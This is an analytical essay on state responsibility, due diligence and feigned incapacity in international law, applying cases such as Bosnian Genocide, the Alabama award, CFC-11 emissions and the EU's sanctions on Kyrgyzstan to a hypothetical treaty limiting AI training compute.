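In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the Court found that the Bosnian Serb forces who carried out the 1995 Srebrenica massacre were not organs of Serbia and that Serbia had not directed the killings. But it held that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent them. States had to use all means reasonably available, and what this required depended largely on their capacity to influence the killers. Serbia had considerable influence because it had been supplying and paying the Bosnian Serb army. The Court also rejected the argument that a state may stand by if its own efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might succeed.

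The most useful ruling for countries that host risky private businesses is a 2011 advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Mining companies need a state to sponsor them before they can work on the international seabed. Nauru, a small island state that could not have borne a large liability, asked for clarification of what a sponsor owes. The Chamber held that a sponsor must have laws and administrative measures that are reasonably suited to making the company comply. If it has them and applies them, it is not liable when the company breaks the rules. The general duties are the same for rich and poor sponsors, because companies would otherwise set up in whichever country had the lightest duties. Only some duties, such as how to apply precaution when the science is uncertain, may vary with a state's capabilities.

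The International Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change takes more account of differences in states' means. States have to prevent significant harm to the climate, and the Court expects more of those with greater resources and technical ability. A poorer state still has to do what it can, and the standard rises as its capacity grows. The Court also said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, because that failure is the state's own act even though the emissions are not.

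The seabed opinion cautions against letting poverty lower the standard, while the climate opinion adjusts it for differences in capacity. The cases differ in that every country has emissions, whereas a state chooses to sponsor a mining company and can decline if it cannot supervise one. Hosting a very large data centre is closer to sponsoring a mine, which is an argument for expecting even a small host state to supervise it properly.

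It is less certain how far due diligence binds states outside such treaties. According to Chatham House, most of the states that have published a position on cyberspace consider it binding there, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not think it is customary law. States also disagree about whether the duty applies only when a government knows of the harm or also when it should have known. UNIDIR reports that in 2021 a UN group of government experts proposed that, in cyberspace, a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the activity or if another state has notified it in good faith, but that it does not have to monitor everything on its territory.

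The International Law Commission is now studying due diligence as a topic of its own, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, produced a first report in 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) responds that the Commission should consider each state's ability while avoiding "a complete relativization of due diligence", and should examine what help other states should give to those that cannot exercise due diligence alone. He also thinks that as technology improves, states should be expected to know more. The work will take years and may not produce a general rule. The International Law Association gave up its own study because it could not find a method that worked across different fields.

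### The excuses

A state that has failed to perform an obligation can plead force majeure under Article 23, but it must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made performance materially impossible. An earthquake that destroyed a port's customs house might qualify. A shortage of inspectors almost never would, because it makes enforcement harder without making it impossible. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration (1990), between New Zealand and France, the tribunal said that greater difficulty or expense is not enough.

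The plea also fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct. This should rule out manufactured incapacity, such as when a finance ministry strikes the inspection unit from every budget. But the Commission's commentary allows for a state that contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith. A government could say that it cut the inspectorate along with everything else in a recession, and sometimes this will be true.

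Domestic law is no defence either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars a party from using its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, and the Articles on State Responsibility contain similar rules. An arbitration tribunal had already applied this principle to Britain in 1872. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. American diplomats gave the British government evidence of what the ship was for, but officials hesitated over whether the law allowed them to seize it, and it sailed in July 1862. The tribunal held that Britain could not excuse its lack of due diligence by pointing to the weakness of its own laws. Britain paid $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

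The *Alabama* award would count against a government that argues its regulator has no legal power to enter a data centre. It is less useful against a government that cites a shortage of staff or money, because tribunals take resources into account when they decide what was reasonable.

### The gap

A government that tolerates a violation by a private actor is in a fairly strong legal position. The violation is not attributable to the government, because it gave no instructions and had no effective control. It may have breached a duty of due diligence, but that depends on what it could reasonably have done, and it controls most of the evidence about that. Nor does it have to prove force majeure. A state needs that defence only once there is a breach, and a plausible lack of means can prevent a breach of due diligence from arising. The rule against relying on a situation of one's own making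 is part of the force majeure defence, so it does not automatically apply here, though a tribunal could well treat underfunding an inspectorate as itself a failure of diligence.

Private actors give a government only limited cover. A treaty partner can prove by inference that the government knew what they were doing, or ensure that it knows by sending a notice. The government cannot excuse inaction by saying that trying would have been pointless or by citing its own statutes. It can still argue that it lacked the resources to act, and a claim of incapacity is most useful in that argument.

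Courts will seldom settle that argument, because an international court can hear a case against a state only if the state consents, and Chatham House expects states accused of cyberattacks to refuse. Partners that conclude for themselves that a state has committed a breach may take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a duty they owe to the offender. France and Switzerland say countermeasures are also allowed when a state breaks a duty of due diligence in cyberspace. A partner that takes countermeasures because it overestimates what an honest government could have done would itself break the law.

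### A laboratory that exceeds the limit

Suppose that an AI agreement requires each party to ensure that nobody on its territory trains a model with more compute than 10,000 H100-equivalents supply in 100 days. A private laboratory trains a model on 40,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days and passes the limit on day 25. Before the run, the technology minister tells the laboratory's director over dinner that nobody will be looking until the autumn. On day 30, another party that has detected the data centre's electricity use sends a formal notice. On day 70, the government replies that its AI regulator has six staff and no power to enter private premises. After the run, the president congratulates the laboratory on a national achievement.

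| Route | What the partners must prove | Result on these facts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | The laboratory is a state organ in law, or depends completely on the state | Fails, since it has its own owners and management |
| Article 5 | The law gave it governmental authority, and it was using that authority in the run | Fails, since training a model for itself is not a public function |
| Article 8 | Officials instructed, directed or effectively controlled this run | Probably fails, since the minister gave permission but no order |
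| Article 11 | The state adopted the run as its own | Probably fails, since congratulations are only praise |
| Due diligence | The government knew or should have known, could reasonably have acted, and did not | Strong |

The dinner is of limited use to the partners. The minister is an organ of the state, so his assurance is attributable to it, but he did not train a model. If the agreement forbids parties to encourage or assist a violation, the assurance is itself a breach, much as arming the contras was. Without such a clause, the assurance mainly helps to prove that the government knew. The partners would also have to show that the conversation took place, and probably only two people were there.

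To succeed under Article 8, they would need evidence such as a contract in which the ministry specified the size of the model, or messages in which officials decided when the run should start. The president could have brought the case under Article 11 by going further and declaring on day 50 that the run would continue until the partners lifted their export controls. That would have been roughly what Khomeini did.

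Due diligence does not require proof that anyone approved of the run. The notice shows that the government knew about it by day 30 at the latest. Seventy days of training remained, accounting for 70% of the compute the laboratory used. The partners have to identify steps the government could have taken, and a regulator with six staff can write to the laboratory, ask the electricity company for its records and apply to a court. The regulator had no power of entry, but a gap in domestic law does not excuse the failure, particularly as the government had seventy days to ask parliament for that power.

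If the country is poor and its regulator really is overwhelmed, the law requires less of the country. It would still have had to send the letter and tell the partners well before day 70 that it needed help. A government that did both and could not stop the run would probably not be in breach.

The partners might receive no compensation even if they won. In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court ordered none for the failure to prevent, because nobody could show with enough certainty that Serbia's efforts would have averted the massacre. The government could likewise argue that the laboratory would have ignored a letter.

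The partners' case would be simplest if the duty to "ensure" were an obligation of result. They would then have to prove only that the run took place on the country's territory and exceeded the limit. The country could cite its six staff only to plead force majeure, and that plea would fail. But the word "ensure" may not create an obligation of result. The seabed treaty also requires sponsoring states to "ensure" that companies comply, and the Chamber read this as a duty of effort. An obligation of result would also put a government that had done everything in its power in the same legal position as the minister at the dinner.

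## How a state's conduct reveals whether it could enforce

Partners often have to judge from a host state's behaviour whether it could have acted on a violation, because they rarely see its staffing plans or a minister's instructions to the head of customs. Some behaviour would be strange in a government that really was unable to enforce the rule. Partners can look at how the state enforces similar rules, whether its efforts rise and fall with diplomacy, at which step its cases fail, how it responds to offers of help, and what it does once others can measure the violations. Each of these tests can mislead them, because an honest government sometimes behaves in the same way.

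### Similar rules that the government cares about

A customs service that cannot find chips should also have trouble finding other small, valuable goods that smugglers mislabel. If its officers regularly catch untaxed cigarettes, which cost the treasury money, they evidently know how to spot a false invoice and have the power to open a crate, so their failure to find chips needs another explanation.

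Research on Latin American cities has taken this comparison furthest. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015) argues that a state with very few staff or little money will enforce all its laws weakly, so uneven enforcement suggests a choice. *Forbearance* (Holland 2016) develops several methods for telling whether politicians are unable or unwilling to enforce a law.

One method examines how enforcement responds to the number of violations. In Santiago, Chile, Holland asked officials in 34 districts how many unlicensed street vendors they had counted and how often they had called in the national police against them. Holland's appendix to *Forbearance* relates the two, leaving aside an error term, as

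operations = vendors × (β₀ + β₁ × budget + β₂ × poverty)

The part in brackets is the number of police operations per vendor. If only money mattered, β₂ would be close to zero. A negative β₂ means a poor district conducts fewer operations than a richer one with the same budget and number of vendors. Holland found that poor districts carried out fewer operations. When she applied the same model to ordinary crime, arrests rose with the number of reported crimes, and poverty did not reduce them. The same police force does both jobs across the city, so a shortage of police cannot easily explain the difference.

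The sample of thirty-four districts is small. Holland treats the estimates with caution, and some were not statistically significant. But her interviews are consistent with the estimates. Officials thought that mayors lost support by enforcing the vending rules in poor districts and gained it elsewhere, and that police corruption mattered little.

Changes over time can be just as informative. Holland's *Why all the illegal street vending* reports that operations against vendors in Bogotá fell sharply after 2003, when the city's mayors began to draw their strongest support from poor voters. The police budget rose in the same period. One of those mayors, Luis Garzón, said he was "not going to tell the police to repress".

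Treaty partners could make similar comparisons, but they would find violations harder to count than street vendors, who work in plain sight. Nobody knows how many restricted chips pass through a port. Partners may have to settle for comparing the state with poorer ones that enforce the same rule, as the shell-company experiment compared firms in rich and poor countries.

An honest government can fail this test because rules that look alike may not be equally hard to enforce. A dog can smell drugs, but an officer needs training to tell a server with restricted chips from an ordinary one. A foreign donor may also have paid for the drugs unit and nothing else. The skills overlap somewhat, as at Kuala Lumpur's airport, where customs found both drugs and mislabelled servers. A partner using this test should therefore compare rules that require the same officers, powers and equipment to enforce.

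### Enforcement that follows diplomacy

A state that lacks the means to enforce a law should enforce it weakly year after year. Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021), in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, argue that marked swings in compliance often indicate that agencies can enforce the law at particular moments. These swings may follow elections within a country or negotiations between countries. In negotiations, a government may begin making arrests when it wants something from a partner and stop after a quarrel.

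Russia's treatment of REvil looks like an example. REvil was a Russian-speaking criminal group that used ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. In 2021 it attacked the meat producer JBS and customers of the software company Kaseya. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reports that President Biden told Vladimir Putin in late 2021 that he expected Russia to act when the United States shared information about particular suspects.

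On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had raided 25 addresses at the United States' request. It arrested 14 people, who faced up to seven years in prison, according to Meduza's *Russian FSB busts ransomware group REvil at U.S. request* (2022). DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022) reports that one of them was allegedly responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had disrupted fuel supplies on the American east coast. By then Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and a security researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity thought the timing was the most interesting thing about the arrests.

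Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In April a Russian Security Council official said that Washington had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek, people wondered whether the suspects would be prosecuted or freed. In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years. According to CyberScoop, four others admitted guilt and went free in 2025 because the court counted their time in detention as their sentence. The court also confiscated luxury vehicles and a large amount of cash.

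The raids are strong evidence that Russia could arrest ransomware criminals on its territory without unacceptable consequences, but weaker evidence that it had been holding back in order to bargain. KrebsOnSecurity notes that American authorities had known the names of REvil's leading members for some time. If the FSB learned them only from Washington, it had previously lacked the information it needed. A security service with the FSB's powers could probably have found the names itself, but it had little reason to try while most of the victims were abroad. The prison sentences also suggest that the crackdown was not staged only for Washington, since the court imposed them long after cooperation had collapsed.

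China openly linked drug enforcement to diplomacy. Chinese companies make many of the chemicals that Mexican cartels turn into fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years. On 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry suspended counternarcotics cooperation with the United States, along with talks on climate change and several other subjects.

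Xi and Biden agreed to resume the cooperation when they met in California in November 2023. Beijing had called US trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute an obstacle to working together, and the United States lifted them at the same time. A joint working group met in January 2024, and in September China began controlling three more fentanyl ingredients. In October 2025 President Trump agreed to halve a tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, and the next month China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America.

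China did not claim incapacity when it suspended the cooperation, so it was not feigning. The episode shows that China could share information and write new controls all along, but it is much weaker evidence that Chinese police could stop the trade. A ministry can put a chemical on a list by decree. Stopping the trade is harder because many small firms sell such chemicals, and some of the chemicals have lawful uses. The suspension of talks with Washington also does not prove that the police stopped pursuing traffickers at home.

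When relations break down, arrests may fall even if nobody has ordered the police to do less, because enforcement often depends on evidence from a partner. American investigators, for example, hold the victims' records in a ransomware case and know which chemicals turned up in a Mexican laboratory. A partner should therefore check whether enforcement also fell in cases that did not depend on foreign evidence.

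### The step at which cases fail

To enforce a rule, somebody has to detect a violation, open a case, order a penalty and carry it out. *Enforcement Process Tracing* (Bozçağa and Holland, 2018) follows these decisions from one office to the next and specifies an expected statistical pattern for comparison. It applies this method to squatters in urban Colombia and building permits in urban Turkey.

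Suppose that customs officers at a port have time to follow up only one tip in five, and choose which ones without regard to the cargo. If they receive 20 tips about chips, the chance that they would ignore all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A partner who learned that they had ignored all 20 would have good reason to suspect that somebody had told them to leave chips alone, unless those tips were vaguer than the rest.

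A partner learns little from a complete absence of inspections, because an agency without staff and an agency ordered not to look behave the same way. Inspections without penalties reveal more, because by the time an inspector has found the servers and written a report, the state has done much of the expensive work. Imposing a fine or cancelling a trading licence would cost it little more.

Holland traced where cases against illegal land occupations in Bogotá stopped. She estimated the number of occupations from about 23,000 new temporary water connections between 2006 and 2011. She then counted how many occupations city inspectors detected, how many cases district officials opened, how many demolition orders the courts approved, and how many of those orders mayors carried out.

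In Lima, open court cases covered roughly 4,500 illegally occupied plots, and officials reported 212 legal evictions. These evictions were on land belonging to the defence ministry, on a private mining concession, and on city property reserved for a wholesale market. Evictions that needed a local mayor's cooperation almost never happened. The authorities could remove squatters when somebody powerful wanted the land, so a general lack of means does not convincingly explain why they left the others in place.

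Slow courts can produce a similar pattern. Courts in Bogotá are supposed to rule on a demolition within six months, but officials told Holland that the average was closer to a year. Cases in Lima took five to ten years, by which time judges found it impractical to remove the residents. In the port country, customs could seize servers in good faith and still see no convictions because prosecutors had too little evidence or courts were backlogged. Penalties that customs can impose without a court are therefore a fairer test.

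A government that wants to hide its lax enforcement also has a reason to stop cases as early as possible. If inspectors never visit the free-trade zone, they write no reports for a partner to ask about.

### An offer of help

A government's response to an offer of help can help show whether it is unable or unwilling to enforce a rule. Help is worth most to a government that wants to enforce the rule and cannot. A government that profits from violations has less use for help, because it would either have to enforce the rule and lose the income, or lose its excuse for not enforcing it. The response is most informative when partners offer people and information instead of money. Either kind of government would welcome a grant, but foreign inspectors working alongside customs would get in the way of officials who are protecting traders that break the rule.

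In the port model without aid, a government gains from lax enforcement as long as the probability that its partners conclude it is cheating stays below one third. A government feigning incapacity therefore does better to refuse a joint team that would end the trade, unless refusing raises that probability above one third. Refusing may raise it that far if partners announce that they will treat an unexplained refusal as strong evidence of cheating. The government would then do better to accept the team and try to make it fail, for instance by warning the traders the night before a visit.

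Pakistan's refusal to let foreign investigators question Khan about his nuclear sales shows how hard such refusals can be to interpret. If officials had been involved in the sales, they would probably have refused. But Khan also knew a great deal about Pakistan's own nuclear weapons, and any government would hesitate to let foreigners question someone with that knowledge.

An honest government may refuse an offer of foreign inspectors because its constitution bars foreign officers from searching private premises, or because it fears they will spy on local companies. Such a government can usually suggest an alternative, such as inspectors from a neutral country or copies of the import records. Suspicion is more reasonable if a government rejects every version of the offer and suggests none of its own.

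### When others can measure the violation

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end its production by 2010, and they had reported production close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but less each year, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of that increase. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested a source in the north.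 At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues thought demolished buildings and accidental production were unlikely causes, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to China soon afterwards and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among foam makers, according to the agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. In 2019 Rigby, Park and colleagues traced the gas using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Their paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, reports that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the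 increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

China's environment ministry rejected these findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties for companies caught making the gas, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. China had already begun inspections in late 2018, but they found far less production than the atmospheric measurements implied.

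Emissions then fell quickly. The table gives estimates in thousands of tonnes a year. The global figures come from *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021), and those for eastern China are based on *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69 | about 15 |
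| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The fall came too early for the Covid-19 pandemic to have caused it. Montzka and colleagues attribute it to tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global fall, with a wide margin of error, so producers in other places probably stopped too. Nobody had identified them, because much of the world had no measuring stations close enough.

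The speed of the fall is good evidence that China could enforce the ban and bear the burden of doing so. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production worldwide averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, so the Chinese share must have been a sizeable business. Yet most of the Chinese production seems to have ended within about a year of the first study. Inspectors found so little of it that many producers probably shut down because they feared being caught or because local officials privately warned them.

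It is less clear whether the government had known about the production and chosen to allow it. A government also needs information to enforce a rule, and the ministry had no network to measure the gas. China could have afforded one, but almost everyone believed that the problem had been solved. Even the scientists who monitor CFC-11 did not report the increase until 2018, about five years after it began. Their measurements may have given the government the information it lacked, and this is the innocent explanation for any rapid improvement after outsiders publish their findings. China denied that the violation was as large as the scientists said, but did not claim that it was unable to enforce the rule.

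Local governments are harder to excuse. Foam factories buy their ingredients by the barrel, and campaigners from abroad found users of CFC-11 within weeks. County officials could have done the same, but they stood to lose tax revenue and jobs. Most likely, local officials tolerated or ignored the trade, and the central government paid little attention until the studies embarrassed it. If so, and if Beijing had claimed in 2017 that it could not control every workshop in Shandong, the claim would have been partly sincere but wrong, because production largely stopped once Beijing made stopping it a priority.

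The improvement came too late to prevent all of the damage. Foam made during those years added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the world's store, and that gas will leak out over decades.

### Reasons for caution

Selective enforcement can reflect honest priorities. In 2012 Barack Obama suspended the deportation of young immigrants who came to the United States as children, even though, as Holland notes, the authorities had the money and agents to deport them. Many people thought this was a humane use of limited powers. A customs service that puts drugs and unsafe food ahead of chips may be serving its citizens reasonably. But such a service should neglect all low-priority goods to a similar degree, so public safety does not explain why it would search for counterfeit handbags but not chips.

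A crackdown can also make a state look more capable than it is. Holland points out that states may manage exceptional operations even if they struggle with routine work. Suppose the port needs 30 of its 40 inspectors to check server shipments properly. It could do this for two weeks before a summit by letting its other checks lapse. The seizures would prove that the officers know how to find chips, but to get the same results all year, the port would have to give up most of its other work. The fall in CFC-11 is more convincing because the first measurements after it covered a whole year, although even a year is a short time to judge an environmental agency.

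All five tests concern what a government can do now, so they can miss incapacity that it deliberately created in the past. If a finance ministry underfunded the inspectorate years ago, customs will fail at similar tasks too, and its director will sincerely welcome foreign help. Brookings' *It's power asymmetry, stupid* argues that capacity comes to reflect what those in power have chosen to invest in. Partners can check past budgets and watch whether the government keeps paying inspectors who were trained with foreign money.

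Partners also should not simply add up the warning signs, because the signs are often not independent. In the earlier illustration, one sign raised the probability of feigning from 40% to 73%, and a second sign of the same strength would raise it to 91% if the two were independent. But an honest government that gives chips a low priority may ignore tips, impose few fines and act only when a partner complains, so one innocent cause can produce three warning signs.

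A government that knows what its partners are looking for can also stage it. It could seize a shipment that the traders had agreed to give up, arrest a few drivers in front of invited cameras, or fine a shell company that has no money. Partners can make this harder by checking whether anyone paid the fine and whether the same owners were trading again a month later. They should give most weight to a fall in violations, if they can measure it independently. The Chinese government could have published false inspection figures, but it could not have altered the air that reached the stations in South Korea and Japan. Even a real fall at one port may only mean that the traders have moved to another.

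## Measures that do not require proof of intent

Partners who judge a government by its conduct will sometimes punish an honest government or believe a dishonest one. Some agreements and laws avoid the question of intent by attaching a consequence to something outsiders can observe, such as a surge in re-exports, or by imposing it on the firm that broke the rule. For example, the port country's partners could agree to stop selling it AI chips once its re-exports pass a certain number. The sales would stop even if the head of customs repeated that he could not check every crate and the partners believed him.

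With the port model's original benefit, aid and penalty, laxity is worth 15 − 35 × 0.2 = 8 if partners see through the excuse only one time in five (q = 0.2). Suppose the partners add an automatic loss L whenever the violations show up in trade records, which happens with probability r. Laxity then pays only when

B + (1 − q)A − qF − rL > 0

With L = 12 and r = 0.8, the expected loss is 9.6. Laxity is now worth 8 − 9.6 = −1.6, so the government does better by enforcing the rule, even though its partners are no better at detecting false excuses than before. The partners do still have to measure the violations. If smugglers hide the goods well enough to bring r below two-thirds, the government again gains from laxity.

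An honest government that cannot stop the trade faces the same loss. Assuming its partners always believed it, it previously received aid worth 5. It now expects 5 − 9.6 = −4.6, and trying harder will not help because it lacks the means.

Two EU systems work roughly this way, as do the labour rules in the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020.

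| | EU: goods rerouted to Russia | USMCA: union rights in Mexican factories | EU: illegal fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Persistent, large-scale rerouting through a country | A factory denies its workers union rights | A state does not control its fishing fleet, waters, ports or fish trade |
| Evidence | Trade statistics | A complaint, then a review by the Mexican government | Catch papers, port inspections and visits |
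| Who decides | All 27 member states together | The two governments, or a panel if they disagree | The European Commission, then a qualified majority of member states |
| Consequence | EU firms may not sell listed goods to the country | The factory's goods lose tariff benefits | The EU refuses fish caught by the country's vessels |
| Exit | The measure lapses or member states lift it | The factory carries out an agreed plan | The state shows that it has fixed the problem |

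### The EU's anti-circumvention tool

Since 2022 the EU has banned exports to Russia of many goods with military uses, but traders have sent some there through other countries. At first the EU sanctioned the firms involved one at a time. In June 2023 it added Article 12f to Regulation 833/2014, its main law on trade with Russia. The article allows the EU to ban sales of particular goods to everyone in a third country.

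The legal test, quoted in Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026), makes this a last resort. The EU must first have taken measures against individual firms and talked to the country's government, and it must be "manifest, given the volume, type or systemic nature of the ongoing circumvention", that these steps were not enough. The country must also present a continuing and particularly high risk. The test does not depend on what the 'country's government knew or wanted, and RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules* notes that the EU does not need to prove an intentional violation.

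According to Euronews (2023), the Commission must analyse the trade data and consult the suspected country before it proposes a ban, and the member states then decide unanimously. The ban is an entry in an annex that names the country and the goods. *Article 12f* (Better Regulation) also forbids EU firms to finance or broker such sales, or to provide technical help with the goods.

Nearly three years passed before the EU used the tool. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), adopted on 23 April 2026, applied it to Kyrgyzstan, a Central Asian country in a customs union with Russia. EU firms may no longer sell Kyrgyzstan computer-controlled machine tools or certain radio equipment, which the EU says Russia uses to make drones and missiles. Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) gives the customs code for the radio equipment, which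 also covers switching and routing equipment, so a Kyrgyz internet provider can no longer buy a European router.

The EU based its case on trade statistics. In the first ten months of 2025, its exports of high-priority goods to Kyrgyzstan were nearly 800% above their level before the invasion, and Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia were up by about 1,200%. The EU also said that repeated talks had not produced effective controls.

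The EU's ban is the same whether Kyrgyzstan's government could not prevent re-exports or chose not to. *EU Passes Long-Delayed 20th Sanctions Package* (Ballesteros and Bacic, 2026) quotes the EU as citing the country's "systematic and persistent failure" to prevent them, while *The European Union imposes sanctions against Kyrgyzstan* (Asia-Plus, 2026) gives the same charge as a "systematic and ongoing inability". Treaty partners choosing between help and punishment, by contrast, would need to know which word was right.

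### Kyrgyzstan's reply

Kyrgyzstan defended its record rather than pleading incapacity. Its foreign ministry said that it had supplied every document the Commission asked for and that the EU had ignored its position, according to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026). Daniyar Amangeldiev, the first deputy head of the cabinet, told RFE/RL before the ban that his government had already restricted exports of weapons and sensitive goods. He also threatened to challenge any ban in court.

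Amangeldiev's best argument was that percentages mislead when trade starts from a low level. If a country bought two machine tools a year before the war, an 800% rise means it now buys eighteen. The newspaper Vecherny Bishkek (2026) reports that the authorities also said imports grew because the country was building infrastructure and power plants and modernising its factories. This could explain some of the imports but not the even faster growth in exports of the same goods to Russia. The EU would still have made a stronger case by publishing the quantities along with the percentages.

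Some of the goods may never have reached Kyrgyzstan. Brooks (2026), in *The Madness of EU Transshipments to Russia*, compares EU countries' reported exports to Kyrgyzstan with the imports Kyrgyzstan records from them. Germany and Italy report more exports than Kyrgyzstan records as imports. Brooks concludes that Kyrgyzstan is often only the destination named on the invoice and that most of the goods go straight to Russia, which lies on the usual road from Europe. As with the servers in the Malaysian trade figures, part of the gap could come from differences in how countries record trade.

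If Brooks is right about most of the trade, even an excellent Kyrgyz customs service could not have stopped it, because the goods never reached Kyrgyzstan. The ban works better here than a demand for stricter Kyrgyz enforcement would, since it stops the sale in the EU. But an exporter willing to falsify the destination could evade the ban by naming another country, such as Kazakhstan.

The goods that do arrive are also hard to stop because members of the customs union do not run routine customs checks on each other's goods. Once a machine tool has cleared Kyrgyz customs, it can travel on to Russia fairly easily. Kyrgyzstan could check who buys such machines, but it would be upholding sanctions it never agreed to. Singapore and Malaysia were in a similar position, since they had no duty to enforce the American chip controls.

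### What has happened since the ban

In June the EU held a one-day seminar on sanctions in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, for banks, exporters and logistics companies. *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan's Russia Trade Under Scrutiny* (Bland, 2026) reports that the EU had been monitoring about 80 categories of goods shipped to the country, about 50 of which had been found in Russian weapons. The EU's export ban covers two customs codes. Freedom for Eurasia, a campaign group, wants the EU to extend the ban to all high-priority goods for which Kyrgyzstan has no established domestic market. It says the goods still going through include integrated circuits, lasers and jet engine parts.

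The Kyrgyz authorities ordered 50 companies to stop operating because they posed a high risk of breaking sanctions (Ismailov, 2026, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*). This suggests the government can close suspect traders when it decides to. But the government did not publish the companies' names, owners or lines of business, so outsiders cannot check whether the same people are trading again under new names.

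The EU has meanwhile continued to sanction individual firms. In July it added three Kyrgyz companies to its list for tighter export controls and banned transactions with a Kyrgyz bank. On 23 November the Commission presented another package. According to the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews (2026), it would bar EU firms from dealing with any crypto company registered in Kyrgyzstan. If all 27 member states agree, this would extend the country-wide approach from goods to finance.

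It is too early to tell whether the ban has reduced the flow to Russia. Kyrgyz exports to the customs union as a whole fell by 5.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan’s exports to the EAEU fell by 5.3%* (2026). The Caspian Post's *Kyrgyzstan’s Trade With EAEU Slips as Exports Drop in Early 2026* (2026) reports a fall of 11.7% for January to April, a period almost entirely before the ban. Unless officials revised the figures, exports in May and June must have been higher than a year earlier. But these totals cover all Kyrgyz exports to the union, so we can learn almost nothing about machine tools from them.

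The broader approach has better evidence. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the EU's bans at first raised the cost of this trade with Russia by only 19%, far less than a fully enforced ban would. Early in 2024 the EU enforced the bans more strictly and put political pressure on intermediary countries, and exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level. The EU had not yet used Article 12f against anyone. The possibility of its use may have helped, but the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of stricter enforcement.

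Leaving the list may be harder than getting onto it. RFE/RL expects Kyrgyzstan to need sustained proof that the re-exports have stopped, and neither the legal test nor the EU's public statements specify how large a fall would be enough. EU sanctions on Russia expire unless member states renew them, normally every six to twelve months, but member states have done so for years. CEPA, a think tank, recommends that governments offer a way out and reward those that change their behaviour. A published threshold would give the Kyrgyz government a clearer reason to act, though traders could aim to stay just below it.

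### Uneven enforcement inside the EU

The EU's own members enforce the export bans unevenly. The European Court of Auditors warns in *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) that exporters can engage in "forum-shopping" by exporting goods through the member state with the weakest checks. The audit covers the period up to the end of 2025, so it does not assess the ban on Kyrgyzstan.

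The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026) reports that auditors found customs offices in the Baltic states ask for more documents than others before they let sensitive goods leave, while those in Italy and Bulgaria ask for fewer. The Commission had received about 2,600 whistleblower reports and passed on only a tenth for follow-up to national authorities, which do not have to say what they did with them. The auditors also criticised the Commission because it monitors the effect of the sanctions on Russia but not how well member states enforce them.

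The sanctions have still worked to a considerable extent. EU trade with Russia fell from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025, and the auditors consider the bans largely effective against direct exports of the goods the Russian military needs most. The remaining weaknesses are rerouting and production by Western companies' subsidiaries outside the EU.

Brooks attributes the German and Italian exports to a deliberate choice. Lithuania and Poland largely stopped the same trade, and he argues that "a few phone calls" would end it elsewhere. The comparison is persuasive because Germany is richer than either country and is bound by the same law. But Germany and Italy also make far more machinery and have more exporters to check, so stopping the trade there would probably take more than phone calls. The auditors cite differences in administrative capacity as one cause of uneven enforcement,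 and this cause may well apply to some of the poorer members.

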